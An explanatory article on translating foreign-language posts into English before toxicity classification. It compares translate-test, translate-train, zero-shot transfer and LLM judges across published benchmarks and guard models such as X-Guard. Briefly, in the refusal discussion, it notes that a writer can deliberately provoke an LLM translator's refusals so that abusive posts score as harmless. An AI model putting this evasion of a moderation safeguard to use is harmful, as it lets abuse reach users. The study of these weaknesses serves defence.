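# Classifying foreign-language text by machine translation: accuracy losses and security risks

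## How a classifier is applied to text in another language

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or sports news and business news. Most classifiers learn from labelled data, meaning texts that people have already sorted by hand, but very little labelled data exists for many of the world's languages. Cross-lingual classification is the attempt to overcome this shortage by transferring a classifier, or its training data, from a language with plenty of labelled data (usually English) to one with little or none. The simplest method is to machine-translate the incoming text into English and then classify the translation. This takes little work, since ready-made translators and classifiers are easy to get, but it places a second model, with errors of its own, between the writer and the classifier.

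### One post, from arrival to decision

Suppose a platform screens English comments with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for insults, threats and other abuse, and then starts receiving comments in Nepali. It has no Nepali comments labelled as toxic or harmless, so it cannot train a Nepali classifier, but it has a translator that covers Nepali. Its engineers build a pipeline with four stages: language detection, translation, scoring and decision. The source text is the comment as its author wrote it.

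The language detector labels each comment with one language. English comments go straight to the classifier and the rest go to the translator. A single label describes some comments poorly, such as those that are half Nepali and half English, or Nepali typed in Latin letters. The detector may still assign one, and the translator then processes the whole comment as text in that language. Moderators often see comments like these. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison of toxicity pipelines in 17 languages by researchers at Meta and two universities, lists language mixing, irregular spelling and deliberate disguise among the features that distinguish online abuse from the text in other classification tasks.

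The translator returns an English text, and the pipeline discards the Nepali one. This removes the original spelling, the slurs and taboos that have no direct English equivalent, and the forms of address that mark respect or contempt in Nepali. It also removes any sign of doubt about the translation. Shi, Mihalcea and Tian (2010), in *Cross Language Text Classification by Model Translation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, observed that off-the-shelf systems typically output only their best translation. If a word had a harmless reading and an abusive one of nearly equal probability, the classifier receives only one of them.

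The classifier turns the English text into a number, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned from English written by people, and machine-translated English differs from that in wording and style. These differences, called translationese, can change the score even when the translation preserves the meaning. The pipeline then compares the score with a threshold that the operator set in advance. At a threshold of 0.7, this comment goes to a moderator. The pipeline outputs only a yes or a no, so the result is the same for a comment that scores 0.71 as for one that scores 0.99.

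No stage can recover what an earlier one threw away. If the insult vanishes in translation, a better toxicity classifier will not find it.

### Counting the errors

A pipeline's builders test it on posts whose correct labels they know and count four outcomes: toxic posts flagged (true positives, TP), toxic posts missed (false negatives, FN), harmless posts flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless posts let through (true negatives, TN). The usual performance measures are ratios of these counts.

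- Accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all posts that the pipeline got right.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of toxic posts that it caught.
- The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that it flagged.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really were toxic. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

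Accuracy is a misleading measure when one class is rare. If one post in a hundred is toxic, a pipeline that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Lowering the threshold catches more toxic posts and flags more harmless ones, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. Researchers who want to compare pipelines without choosing a threshold plot one rate against the other over all thresholds and take the area under the curve (AUC):

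AUC = ∫ TPR(t) dFPR(t)

Here TPR(t) and FPR(t) are the true- and false-positive rates at threshold t. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance. *Translate, then Detect* relies mainly on this measure. It is a fair way to compare pipelines, but an operator still has to pick a threshold, and one tuned on native English may be wrong if translation lowers all the scores slightly.

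### Where the English text comes from

A neural translator has an encoder and a decoder. The one described in *Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Classification Using Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Eriguchi, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which is typical of its period, first splits the source text into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces shared by English and French. The encoder turns each piece into a list of numbers that reflects the piece and its context. The decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism weights the encoder's outputs by their relevance to the next piece, and the decoder assigns a probability to every piece in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation y of a source text x is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, P(y | x) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x). Training on existing translations,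 in this case 36 million English–French sentence pairs, adjusts the model to make those translations more probable. This objective gives no extra weight to an insult, even though a toxicity classifier's result may depend on that word alone.

The probabilities alone don't determine which translation to output. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) used two common procedures. Beam search keeps the most probable partial translations at each step, four in these experiments, and outputs the best one at the end. Nucleus sampling draws the next piece of text at random from the smallest group of candidates whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, here 80%, so it can give a different translation each time. The paper used beam search for incoming text. By default, it also translated each sentence separately, which deprives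 the translator of context from the neighbouring sentences. Translators that had not been adapted to whole documents handled them poorly, often translating only the first sentence.

A large language model translates without a separate encoder. Its prompt contains the source text and a request for a translation, and the model continues with the most likely text, which is the translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) traces this ability to bilingual passages that happened to be in the training text, such as a sentence followed by its translation with the languages named. It also reports that models without special training for translation usually perform worse than dedicated translators, especially in low-resource languages (those with little text or labelled data to train on). The comparison it cites dates from 2023, so it is weak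 evidence about current models. Unlike dedicated translators, a language model trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to translate an abusive post, which *Translate, then Detect* treats as a key risk. The classifier then receives a polite English refusal instead of the post and presumably scores it as harmless.

### Four routes

The Nepali pipeline is an example of translate-test, which means translating the incoming text into the classifier's language and then classifying the translation. The name comes from research, where the incoming text is the test set. Artetxe and colleagues compare it with two alternatives that don't translate the incoming text.

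In translate-train, the builder translates the labelled English examples into the target languages, keeps their labels, and trains a multilingual classifier on the result. The classifier then labels Nepali posts without translation. The builder translates the examples once instead of translating every post, but has to know before training which languages the posts will be in.

Zero-shot transfer classifies foreign-language text without a translator. The builder takes a model trained on unlabelled text in many languages, trains it further on labelled English examples, and applies it directly to Nepali. The more similarly the model represents Nepali and English sentences with the same meaning, the better this works.

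Direct judgement by a large language model is the newest of the four methods. The operator describes the policy in a prompt, adds the post in its original language, and asks for a verdict, with no labelled examples or training. The quality still seems to depend on English. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, build on earlier findings that language models classify a language better when their internal representations of it align with those of English. They also found that alignment with English predicts translation quality at least about as well as alignment between the two languages being translated, and they read this as new evidence that the models use English as an internal pivot. If they are right, direct judgement may also involve a kind of translation, which nobody can inspect.

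The judge in *Translate, then Detect* returned only a label, "toxic" or "not toxic", which leaves an operator no threshold to adjust when moderators complain about false alarms. The paper also tested a mixture, in which a language model judges the English translation. It calls translate-test with a conventional classifier "translate-classify", direct judgement "judge" and the mixture "translate-judge". Which route is more accurate depends on the language, the task and the translator.

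### From paired documents to pretrained models

Early cross-lingual classifiers used bilingual dictionaries and word statistics rather than machine translation. Fortuna and Shawe-Taylor (2005), in *The use of machine translation tools for cross-lingual text mining*, used machine translation, but only to prepare training material. Their method took documents paired with their translations and computed a shared space in which the two members of a pair lie close together. A classifier trained on English documents in that space could then sort French ones. The human-translated corpus available to them was the record of the Canadian parliament, but they wanted to sort news, so they made their own pairs by machine-translating news articles. For one news category, classifying across English and French gave an average precision of 79% to 80% with these pairs and 47% to 60% with the parliamentary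 ones, compared with 83% to 85% for classifiers working within one language. Rough translations of news were therefore more useful for training than good translations of parliamentary text. Their system also didn't need to translate anything once it was in use, which they considered an advantage because translation was slow.

Banea, Mihalcea and colleagues (2008), in *Multilingual Subjectivity Analysis Using Machine Translation*, tried to separate opinion from factual statement in Romanian and Spanish. They used machine translation to produce labelled training sentences, and their best Romanian classifiers were right on 66% to 69% of 504 test sentences. Labelling every sentence an opinion would have scored 54%. They also ran translate-test as an upper bound on their other experiments, and it scored 71.8% in Romanian and 73.4% in Spanish. The test sentences were human translations from English,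 which may have raised the scores of a method that translates them back.

Shi and colleagues translated the classifier itself instead of the training or test data. Their English classifier gave each word a weight for each topic, and they transferred these weights to Chinese or French words using translation probabilities that depended on the topic. For example, "bush" is more likely to mean a shrub in a text about botany. On Chinese sports news, a classifier trained on Chinese reached an F-score of 95.2. Translating the training data gave 81.2, translating the test data 82.7, and translating the weights 83.9. Further training on Chinese documents that the classifier had labelled itself raised the last score to 91.9. Differences between English and Chinese news, as well as bad translation, therefore caused much of the shortfall, and a builder can reduce it by training on unlabelled Chinese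 text.

Eriguchi and colleagues then used only part of a translator. They trained one between English and French, discarded the decoder, and attached a classifier to the encoder. After training on English product reviews alone, the classifier sorted French reviews into positive and negative with 81.3% accuracy. The same design with an encoder that started untrained reached 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Multilingual pretrained models such as mBERT (2019) and XLM-R (2020) removed the need for a translator even in training, since they learn from plain text in many languages. Zero-shot transfer became the standard approach, and in 2023 Artetxe and colleagues complained that researchers often left translate-test out of their comparisons.

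### A translate-first system: X-Guard

Translate-test has since returned in the guard models that screen chatbot inputs and outputs. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes one for 132 languages. The model's language detector sends English text straight to the safety model and all other text to the translator. The detector also looks for prompts that switch between languages, which are translated one part at a time.

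The translator is a version of mBART-50, which already translated 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that its makers had trained it without harmful text, so they trained it further on about 39,000 chatbot responses to safety-testing prompts. Google's translation service had translated these responses into all 132 languages. BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference translation, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages mBART-50 already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1 in the new ones, where translations were still poor.

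The safety model has about three billion parameters. It takes the English text and generates a short assessment, then "safe" or "unsafe", then codes for any rules the text breaks. It was trained on labels from a group of other models, where a text was labeled unsafe if at least two of them classified it that way. The table gives the results. The false-positive rate was calculated from the share of safe texts that the system let through.

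| | English | 132 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 500 | 65,086 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Recall on unsafe texts | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.23 |

On non-English text, the system missed roughly 12,500 of 35,613 unsafe texts and flagged about 6,800 of 29,473 safe ones. More than half of that test set was unsafe, a much higher share than in an ordinary comment section. If the same rates held on 10,000 comments of which 100 were unsafe, moderators would receive 65 unsafe comments and nearly 2,300 harmless ones. They could not raise a threshold to reduce the false alarms, because the safety model outputs a label without a score.

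The drop from 97% to 70% is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to translation. The foreign test texts were translations of 500 English-language responses, so part of the drop may come from translating out of English, a step that a post written in Nepali never goes through. But such a post would contain slang that translated text lacks, and Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system handles native slang badly. They trace the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures and call the system a proof of concept.

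Anyone who wants to rely on such a pipeline needs to know how much translation reduces accuracy on ordinary text, and what changes when a writer chooses words for how they will be translated into English.

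## Choosing between translating the text and classifying it directly

Translate-test lets an operator use English classifiers, which are usually built on the most labelled data and the strongest pretrained models. A platform that already screens English comments needs only a translator to start covering Nepali, and it has only one classifier to retrain when its rules change. Moderators who read only English can also read the exact text the classifier scored.

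A direct classifier works on the original text, including the spelling, slang and forms of address that a translator discards. It can also learn to detect harms that English training data hardly covers. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of caste and of incitement between religious communities in India. An English classifier trained without such examples may fail to flag a caste insult even when the translation is perfect.

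Translate-train also classifies the original text, and a few bad translations among thousands of training examples do limited harm. In translate-test, a bad translation of a post can cause that post to be misclassified. A large language model can be asked to classify a post without a translator or labelled examples. How much each advantage matters depends on the task and the language.

### What a better English model is worth

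Until 2023 most researchers regarded translate-test as a weak baseline, partly because they used the translations supplied with each benchmark. Artetxe and colleagues found that these varied a lot in quality. On XNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, an English classifier scored 76.8% on the supplied translations and 79.9% on translations by NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. On XCOPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, scores were 3 points higher with the supplied translations than with NLLB's. Earlier studies had ranked translate-test last on XNLI and first on XCOPA, partly because the supplied translations differed in quality.

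The paper then compared the routes on six benchmarks, using NLLB for all translation. The multilingual model was XLM-R, and the English models were RoBERTa, which is the English counterpart of XLM-R, and the newer DeBERTa. All three are the same size apart from their vocabularies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over languages. "Adapted" means the researchers also adjusted the translator and the training data to each other.

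| Classifier and route | XNLI (inference) | PAWS-X (paraphrase) | MARC (review stars) | XCOPA (cause and effect) | XStoryCloze (story endings) | EXAMS (school exams) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, zero-shot | 80.1 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 36.0 | 69.6 |
| XLM-R, translate-train | 84.3 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 86.7 | 35.2 | 70.9 |
| XLM-R, plain translate-test | 79.3 | 86.9 | 58.0 | 68.6 | 84.8 | 34.9 | 68.8 |
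| XLM-R, adapted translate-test | 84.6 | 89.3 | 58.8 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 35.0 | 70.8 |
| DeBERTa, plain translate-test | 81.0 | 87.1 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 92.1 | 46.1 | 73.7 |
| DeBERTa, adapted translate-test | 86.7 | 90.3 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

With XLM-R as the classifier on both routes, adapted translate-test scored 70.8 and translate-train 70.9. Replacing XLM-R with DeBERTa raised the translate-test score by 5.4 points. In these tests, translation helped only because it let the researchers use a stronger classifier. With RoBERTa, a fairer match for XLM-R, translate-test led translate-train by 2.0 points, compared with 5.3 with DeBERTa.

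The lead also varied widely between tasks. Adapted translate-test with DeBERTa beat translate-train by 13.7 points on XCOPA but lost by 1.6 on MARC, which involves predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Results from the plain versions roughly separate the effect of translation from the effect of changing the model. Translating the text but keeping XLM-R lowered the score by 0.5 points on XCOPA and 2.6 on MARC. Switching from XLM-R to DeBERTa then raised it by 9.1 points on XCOPA but only 0.2 on MARC.

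This makes sense given what the tasks require. An XCOPA question depends on knowing how the world works (for example, that a dropped glass tends to break), and stronger English models are better at that. A review's rating often shows in plain words of praise or complaint, which a weaker model can pick up just as well. Artetxe and colleagues measured this difference with no translation involved. They trained and tested an English-only model and a multilingual one on the same English data and subtracted the accuracies:

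Δ = acc_mono(English, English) − acc_multi(English, English)

Each bracket lists the language of the training data, then that of the test data. This gap was the largest source of loss on XStoryCloze, another commonsense task, and had no effect on MARC. A builder can run the same check before paying for a translator. If the best English model barely outperforms the multilingual one on English examples of the task, translate-test offers little benefit.

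Translate-test is also more sensitive than translate-train to the choice of translator. Moving from the supplied XNLI translations to NLLB's raised its score by 3.1 points, but translate-train's by only 0.2. Every route does worse on low-resource languages, because the multilingual model represents them badly and the translator makes more mistakes in them.

Several of these benchmarks are translations of English originals, which may make translate-test look better than it is. Artetxe and colleagues point out that the known side effects of such benchmarks favour translate-train, so the bias could go in either direction. But translate-test also did worse on MARC, which consists of reviews that customers wrote in their own languages.

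### Toxic comments in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* comes closer to a real moderation pipeline because people wrote its test comments in the original language and human annotators labelled them. The paper built 27 pipelines from five translators and nine toxicity classifiers. The translators were NLLB and four language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, the standard Llama 3.1 8B, and a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for translation. Eight of the classifiers were conventional and the ninth was a language-model judge.

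The paper distinguishes two kinds of direct classifier. An in-distribution classifier was trained on the same dataset the test comments come from. An out-of-distribution classifier supports the language but was trained on other data, for example a model trained on French social media posts and used to classify French video comments. Most operators without their own labeled data are in the second situation. The table gives the AUC of the best pipeline of each kind.

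| Language | Direct, out-of-distribution | Direct, in-distribution | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
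| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu | 0.38–0.46 | – | 0.44–0.49 |

Translation beat the out-of-distribution classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. In four of those 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), however, both scores were below 0.5, which means toxic comments tended to rank below harmless ones. When even the best of many pipelines does worse than chance, I would suspect the data or the labels before the choice between translating and classifying directly.

 

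Excluding the six languages in the last row, translation did better than direct classification in nine of the remaining ten, often by a wide margin, and did worse only in Arabic. These results are strong evidence about those ten languages but tell us almost nothing about the six excluded.

Two features of the comparison favour translation. First, each score is from the best of several pipelines, picked after the test, and there were more translated pipelines to pick from. This doesn't explain much of the result, because translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when both routes used the same multilingual classifier. Second, the Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish comments come from a multilingual edition of Jigsaw, the English comment dataset used to train toxic-bert. The best translated pipeline for each of these four languages used toxic-bert, which had probably learned much the same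 definition of toxicity as the annotators used. An operator with its own rules would probably see a smaller advantage from translation.

The paper also reports that translation helps more in languages with more web text and with better translations, especially when NLLB is the translator. If so, translation helps least in languages where labelled data is scarcest. But half of the 12 languages compared by web text are the ones where nothing beat chance, and the comparison by translation quality covers only seven languages. Amharic also runs against the trend, since it has the least web text of all 17 languages but scored 0.99 with Llama 3.1 8B as the translator. That score is surprising for such a small model, and someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

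Language models were the better translators here. GPT-4o was part of the best translated pipeline in nine of the 17 languages, and NLLB in none. But language models can refuse to translate a comment. Standard Llama 3.1 refused at most a few comments in a thousand in about half the languages, up to roughly 5% in most others, and far more in Thai. Even a low refusal rate matters because the refused comments are likely to be among the most abusive, and a writer can provoke refusals on purpose.

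Fine-tuning Llama on translation data lowered its refusal rate, and the tuned model gave a valid translation of every previously refused comment that annotators checked. Fine-tuning also raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text, but lowered accuracy in some low-resource languages.

### When labelled posts exist in the language

In *Translate, then Detect*, even a classifier trained on labelled posts clearly outperformed translation only in Russian, by 0.07. It was 0.01 ahead in Spanish, level in French and Italian, and behind in Amharic, German and Turkish.

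In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues tested harder material, using posts full of slang and technical terms from underground forums where criminals trade tools and advice. GPT-4 translated the posts into English. In the first task, a classifier based on word counts had to identify the type of crime discussed in 1,638 Spanish and 1,773 German posts that native speakers had labelled. In the second, a classifier had to predict whether each of 11,160 posts in five languages contained a link or file that antivirus services consider malicious.

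| Task | F-score, original text | F-score, translated text |
|---|---|---|
| Crime type, Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Crime type, German | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Malicious content, five languages | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Mischinger and colleagues conclude that classifying the translations is as effective as classifying the originals. The differences are tiny, but the Spanish test set had only 303 posts, too few to reveal a small loss. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each version of the posts, so the one that classified translations had also been trained on translations. The result therefore shows that GPT-4's English translations keep most of the information these tasks need, but not that a classifier trained on English forums would work on translated Spanish posts.

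The quality of the labels mattered much more than whether the posts were translated. When the researchers trained the crime-type classifier on labels from GPT-4 instead of people, the Spanish F-score fell to 0.61 on both the original and the translated posts. One of the researchers labelled 300 translated posts per language and agreed with the native speakers on 93% of them, so English-speaking experts can do at least some of the labelling, which may make human labels cheaper.

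### Multilingual guard models

The strongest case for direct classification today comes from guard models that screen chatbot prompts and responses in many languages, although most of these models still depend on translation during training.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained guards for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples, 1.47 million of them machine-translated from English. This is largely translate-train, which assumes that a harmful English prompt is still harmful after translation. A human check supported this assumption, as the majority verdicts on originals and translations agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

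They also trained some versions only on the translated examples and others only on the remaining data, which were real multilingual conversations with chatbots. On a benchmark translated from English, one of their models had an F-score of 85.0 after training on translations and 64.7 after training on real conversations. On a second group of benchmarks, the two versions tied at 74.6. The first benchmark came from the same English dataset as the translated training examples, which probably explains much of the gap. A builder who tests a guard on translated English prompts could easily overrate it.

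The finished model did worse on some text from native speakers. It caught 85% of the toxic posts in an English set, but 65% in a Ukrainian set and 46% in a set of Thai tweets, even though Thai was one of its training languages. Thai was also among the weakest languages for translation in *Translate, then Detect*, so neither method works well for it. Mixed-language text was less of a problem. Rewriting a benchmark's English requests to switch between languages lowered the F-score from 94 to 89.

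Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, needed far less data. They started with 30,000 English examples and 6,000 that GPT-4o-mini had translated into other languages, then trained the model on harder variants with slang and local references. They graded each variant's difficulty by translating it back into English and measuring how much it differed from the original prompt. The variants that differed most came last in training, and translate-test would presumably handle these worst too. On a benchmark of toxic prompts, the guard had an F-score of 91.0 in the languages it had trained on and 86.9 in three others. A guard trained only on English scored 78.5 and 61.4.

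The two guards from 2026 are harder to judge. Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate to produce their data, including the test set, in ten Indian languages, so the lead they report over an earlier guard was measured on translated text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's report on its own product, describes small guards trained on synthetic prompts in 46 languages. Every language appears in both harmful and harmless examples so that the model does not learn to treat a foreign language as a warning sign. The smaller guard averaged an F-score of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, but these consist mainly of English prompts.

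Kumar et al. and Yang et al. compared their guards with other guards that read the original text, but not with a good English guard applied to translations. We therefore can't tell from their results whether it is better to translate the text or classify it directly.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

*Translate, then Detect* used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether comments were toxic. In six of the seven languages with the least web text, Llama was more accurate on translations than on the original comments. A conventional classifier applied to translations was more accurate still in six of the seven. However, in six of these seven languages, no conventional pipeline ranked comments better than chance, so the accuracies may mostly reflect how often each system labelled comments toxic. In languages with more web text, the differences were small.

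Translation made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4, a stronger model. When Mischinger and colleagues used it to label the forum posts by crime type, its F-score was 0.81 on the originals and 0.80 to 0.81 on the translations. GPT-4 was less accurate than the classifiers trained on human labels, particularly in Spanish, where its F-score was 0.74 and theirs was 0.85.

Newer models can still fail badly in particular languages. Al Ali and colleagues tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, in versions with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on sorting short texts in 44 languages into seven topics. Results were satisfactory overall, but Ministral 3 had an F-score of only about 20 in Amharic. For each model, the best measure of a language's alignment with English had a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.97 with the model's score in that language. Measuring alignment requires translated sentence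 pairs but no labelled examples, so a builder can use it to find weak languages early.

All of these judges are well behind the best current models, so their results are a poor reason to rule out having a frontier model judge the original text directly. A builder can test this in an afternoon.

### A decision procedure

1. **Collect a test set first.** It should contain a few hundred real posts in the target language, labelled by people who read that language. Annotators who see only translations will miss whatever the translator dropped, which makes translate-test look better than it is. With 300 posts and an accuracy near 85%, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so small differences between routes mean little.

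2. **Check that some route works at all.** If every AUC is close to 0.5, as in the six languages above, look for a fault in the labels or the data. If there is none, leave the decisions to human moderators.

3. **If there are labelled posts to train on, use them.** About a thousand per language were enough for the forum classifiers. For a single language, train on the original text and keep translate-test as a comparison. For several languages, translating everything into English and training one classifier on the translations is simpler and may cost almost nothing in accuracy, provided the translator is good.

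4. **If there are none, have a native speaker check the translator.** A hundred real posts will show whether it copes with slang and insults. Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute: in the forum study they mostly favoured Google Translate or DeepL, while the human experts preferred GPT-4.

5. **If the translations are good, start with translate-test.** It has the most to offer when the task depends on inference or general knowledge. When the task depends on tone or wording, or the posts mix languages or involve local forms of abuse, test a multilingual guard alongside it. If the translator is a language model, count its refusals and send those posts to a moderator.

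6. **If the translations are poor, use translate-train or an existing guard that covers the language.** Both suffer less from a weak translator, but their scores on translated benchmarks are no guide to how they will do on real posts.

7. **Run a current language model on the same test set, with and without translation.** It needs no training, and the published comparisons are too old to predict the result.

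The Nepali platform has no labelled comments, so it starts at step 4. *Translate, then Detect* does not include Nepali among its 17 languages, and Hindi, the closest relative it does include, is one of the six where nothing worked. The platform will therefore have to decide using its own test set.

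## Measuring the accuracy lost in translation

A classifier can fail on a translated post because the translation dropped the word or nuance that decides the label, which Artetxe and colleagues call information loss. It can also fail when the translation keeps everything that matters but differs in style from the English the classifier was trained on, which they call distribution shift. Developers need to know which problem is causing the errors, because training the classifier on translated text can reduce distribution shift but can't recover lost information.

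### What drops out of the text

The table gives an example of each of six features that a translator can lose. The translations are plausible but were invented for illustration.

| Feature | Source text | What a local reader understands | Possible translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | Spanish: "Mi camello no contesta" | My drug dealer isn't answering | My camel isn't answering |
| Negation | French: "J'en veux plus" | I don't want any more | I want more |
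| Irony | Chinese: "呵呵" | A dismissive laugh | Hehe |
| Insult | Japanese: "Kisama!" | A contemptuous "you" | You! |
| Name | Turkish: "Savaş geliyor" | Savaş (a man's name) is coming | War is coming |
| Dialect | Mexican Spanish: "Te voy a coger" | A sexual threat | I'm going to catch you |

The French sentence is ambiguous in writing because casual French drops the "ne" that would mark it as negative. Whether a translation error matters depends on the task. Translating a word for "drug dealer" as "camel" defeats a classifier that looks for drug sales, but it would barely affect one that sorts posts into positive and negative.

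*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced the NLLB translator, lists wrong names, wrong genders, wrong numbers and reversed meanings among the catastrophic errors of machine translation. Milder losses can be harder to spot. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a study of Singapore's colloquial English, reports that abuse that depends on context is hard to detect and may disappear in translation.

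Even a perfect translation can get the wrong label. *Translate, then Detect* points out that judgements of toxicity depend on cultural norms, so English-speaking annotators may disagree with local annotators about the same remark.

### Abuse that the source text did not contain

A machine translator can also insert an insult that is absent from the source, which researchers call added toxicity. Sometimes it mistranslates a harmless word. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "a gangly child", whose Catalan translation included a word meaning "bastard". At other times it hallucinates a word with no counterpart in the source, as when the French translation of "I love being chubby" included a vulgarity.

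The paper used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", came from templates filled with nearly 600 descriptions of people. Word lists flagged none of the English sentences, but they flagged between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The researchers had excluded languages with higher rates because they considered those word lists faulty, which partly explains the 5% maximum. Translations of sentences with nonsense descriptions were flagged most often (3.0%), followed by those with terms for sexual orientation (1.5%).

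Native speakers then checked the flagged sentences. Fewer than 1% were false alarms in Spanish, French, Catalan and Basque, compared with 36% in Persian and 59% in Simplified Chinese, although only 49 Chinese sentences had been flagged. A language's rate of added toxicity had no clear correlation with overall translation quality (r = −0.06), so a good average quality score for a language does not mean that its translations contain little added toxicity.

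All of these translations were from English. Translate-test translates into English, so its rate could be quite different. But even a low rate would matter to a moderator. If translation added an insult to 0.5% of harmless comments and the classifier flagged all of those, a set of 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, would produce about 50 extra false alarms.

The opposite error, deleted toxicity, receives less attention. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation for 1,600 languages, concentrates on added toxicity because users of translation find it more objectionable. A moderation platform has to count both, since deleted toxicity lets abuse through. The paper also presents OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages. When trained only on English and Spanish, it averaged an AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages. A builder can use a classifier like this to score both the source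 text and its translation and measure how often the scores differ. An AUC of 0.82 is probably good enough to compare translators, but not to decide which version of a single post is right.

In October 2017, an apparent translation error led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that wished people good morning in Arabic. The post's photo showed him next to a bulldozer, a type of vehicle that attackers had used before. According to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), a police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him shortly afterwards.

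The newspaper Haaretz, as quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, reported that Facebook had translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Magid writes that the greeting and "hurt them" differ by a single letter in colloquial Arabic. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) notes that police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account. If the account is accurate, the translation error caused harm without anyone tricking the translator.

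### A style the classifier has not seen

Translated text tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than original writing, and it carries traces of the source language's grammar. These features are called translationese. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained detectors on surface features, such as sentence length, the frequency of common words and the order of parts of speech, to tell original texts from human translations. The detector was right 99.8% of the time on German passages of about 2,000 tokens from the European Parliament, and 96.7% of the time on a smaller collection restricted to confirmed native speakers.

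Language models leave the same traces as human translators. The English detector labelled about 93% of passages translated by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B as translations, although it had been trained only on human translations. People may not notice the difference between original and translated text. For example, one of the strongest signs of original German was a higher frequency of the word "auch" ("also").

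The models also produced translationese when they wrote directly in another language. The detector labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. The rates were similar in Spanish but lower in Greek and Pashto, and close to zero in English on the restricted collection. The models may work partly in English internally, or their German and Spanish training data may contain many translations, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A native speaker who judged a small sample of German sentences did not identify any of Gemini's as translated. Test posts written by a language model are therefore a poor substitute for native ones, even if they read naturally.

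Detecting translationese doesn't prove that it causes classification errors. A detector can find a pattern across 2,000 tokens that doesn't change a classifier's score for a twelve-word comment, so the effect on accuracy has to be measured separately.

### Splitting the loss in two

Artetxe and colleagues did this using only labelled English data. They translated the training and test sets into another language and back (round-trip translation), keeping the original labels. They then trained one classifier on the original texts and another on the round-trip texts.

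In the formulas below, acc(A, B) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on A and tested on B.

Information lost = [acc(original, original) − acc(round-trip, round-trip)] / 2

Distribution shift = [acc(round-trip, round-trip) − acc(original, round-trip)] / 2

In the first formula, each classifier is tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so the drop comes from information lost in translation rather than from a difference in style. In the second formula, both classifiers are tested on the same round-trip texts, but only one of them was trained on that style. A round trip has two translation steps, so dividing by two gives the loss for one.

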